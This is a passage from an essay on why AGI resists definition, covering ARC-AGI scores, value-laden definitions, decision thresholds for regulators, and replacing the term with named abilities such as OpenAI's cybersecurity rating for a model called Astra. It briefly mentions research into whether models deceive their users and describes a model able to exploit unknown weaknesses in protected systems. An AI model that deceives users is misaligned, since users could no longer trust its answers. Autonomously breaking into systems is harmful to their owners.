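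Some of the evidence is also out of date. The argument failed under Chollet's family because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Newer models score close to the maximum on that test, but the argument might still fail, since ARC Prize doesn't treat even a near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI. The procedure nevertheless rates ARC-AGI high for testability, because its rule for testability requires only a reproducible measurement. A judge who had to answer yes or no would also need to know what score counts as a pass.

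The battery and ARC-AGI have identical ratings in the last two rows of the table, although they measure different things and could easily give conflicting results for the same system. Observers can use these ratings to rule out vague definitions, but not to choose between two good ones.

### Why evidence alone won't bring agreement

Aguilera Briones suspects that AGI resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Gallie had in mind terms from politics, art and morality that people never stop arguing over how to apply, because the terms praise as well as describe. "Intelligence" also carries praise, so two people can know all the same facts about a machine and still disagree about whether it should be called intelligent.

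Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, sees a value judgment in the Charter's definition. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition ranks productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgment. In a test that weighted tasks by wages, for example, the 40 hours a week a daughter spends looking after her father without pay would count for nothing, but the same work would count in full if she were paid to do it for a neighbor. A machine that was very bad at caring for frail old people would therefore look more or less general depending on how much of that care was paid.

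Values also affect how sure a judge should be before saying yes. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to apply strict safety rules to a model, and thinks missing a real AGI would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The regulator should act once the probability of AGI exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A court deciding whether a contract has ended might consider the two mistakes equally bad, and wait until the probability passes 50 percent. If both estimate the probability at 30 percent, they should give opposite rulings even though they agree on the probability. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point without numbers, and designed the five criteria for public verdicts rather than for forecasts or early warnings.

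Parts of the dispute are still questions of fact, such as whether Astra remembers an instruction after a week. The choice of definition also matters less as systems improve, because a machine that satisfied every serious definition would be an AGI whichever one a judge preferred. Observers could therefore agree on a list of definitions and call a system an AGI if it meets all of them, not an AGI if it meets none, and leave the question open if it meets only some. The weakness of this rule is that whoever adds the strictest definition to the list gets a veto over calling a system an AGI.

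People sometimes settle the meaning of a disputed word by appointing a body to decide. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote added no new facts about Pluto, and some astronomers still object, but textbooks changed, partly because astronomers already accepted the Union's authority over names and nobody's revenue depended on the result. AGI has no such body, and the companies that know most about the systems have the most to gain or lose from the verdict.

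Countries that buy AI from abroad have little say in the verdict. According to figures that Aguilera Briones cites, 19 Latin American countries produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 percent of global AI investment. If their laws refer to thresholds written elsewhere, whoever sets those thresholds can change what the laws cover. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when their definition no longer suited them, but a country that has only adopted a foreign standard has no part in revising it.

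One objection is that shared standards are useful, since they let countries compare results and spare small states from writing their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this and asks only that each state keep enough expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse a revision. This seems sensible and much cheaper than building a rival model. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in the proposal, which grew out of earlier work on how states can control the algorithms they use.

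### Doing without the word

Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". If he is right, the simplest response to disagreement over whether a system is AGI is to stop asking for a verdict and describe the system's particular abilities instead.

OpenAI already does this when it decides how to release a model. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Fried, such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and restricted the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era had no comparable effect on what anyone was allowed to do. Much safety research doesn't need the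 term either, since a researcher can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether it is an AGI.

Named abilities are easier to test than AGI, but someone still has to judge them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions about its cybersecurity levels, an arrangement closer to the 2019 contract than to the 2025 one. Words like "well-protected" also need a definition. These problems are smaller than those AGI raises, because experts who disagree about intelligence can often agree on whether a model has broken into a particular server.

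The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is that it was invented for an ability that a list of abilities leaves out. A collection of narrow programs could do everything on the list, but people who ask about AGI want to know whether one system can deal with whatever comes next. A replacement such as "broadly capable AI" would have to express the same idea, and people would start arguing again about how broad and how capable the system must be.

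Companies have also made promises about AGI. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the company dropped the term as irrelevant just as its products approached the definition in its Charter, nobody could say when the promise took effect. This gives outsiders a reason to keep the term even if the companies stop using it, and to hold each company to the definition it published when it made the promise.

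Laws and contracts usually work better with named abilities or dates than with the term "AGI", because the people applying them need an answer on a particular day. In public debate, the term does little harm when the speaker defines it. If Huang had repeated his March definition in September, he would have been claiming that Astra could create a billion-dollar company, and readers could have asked him for an example.
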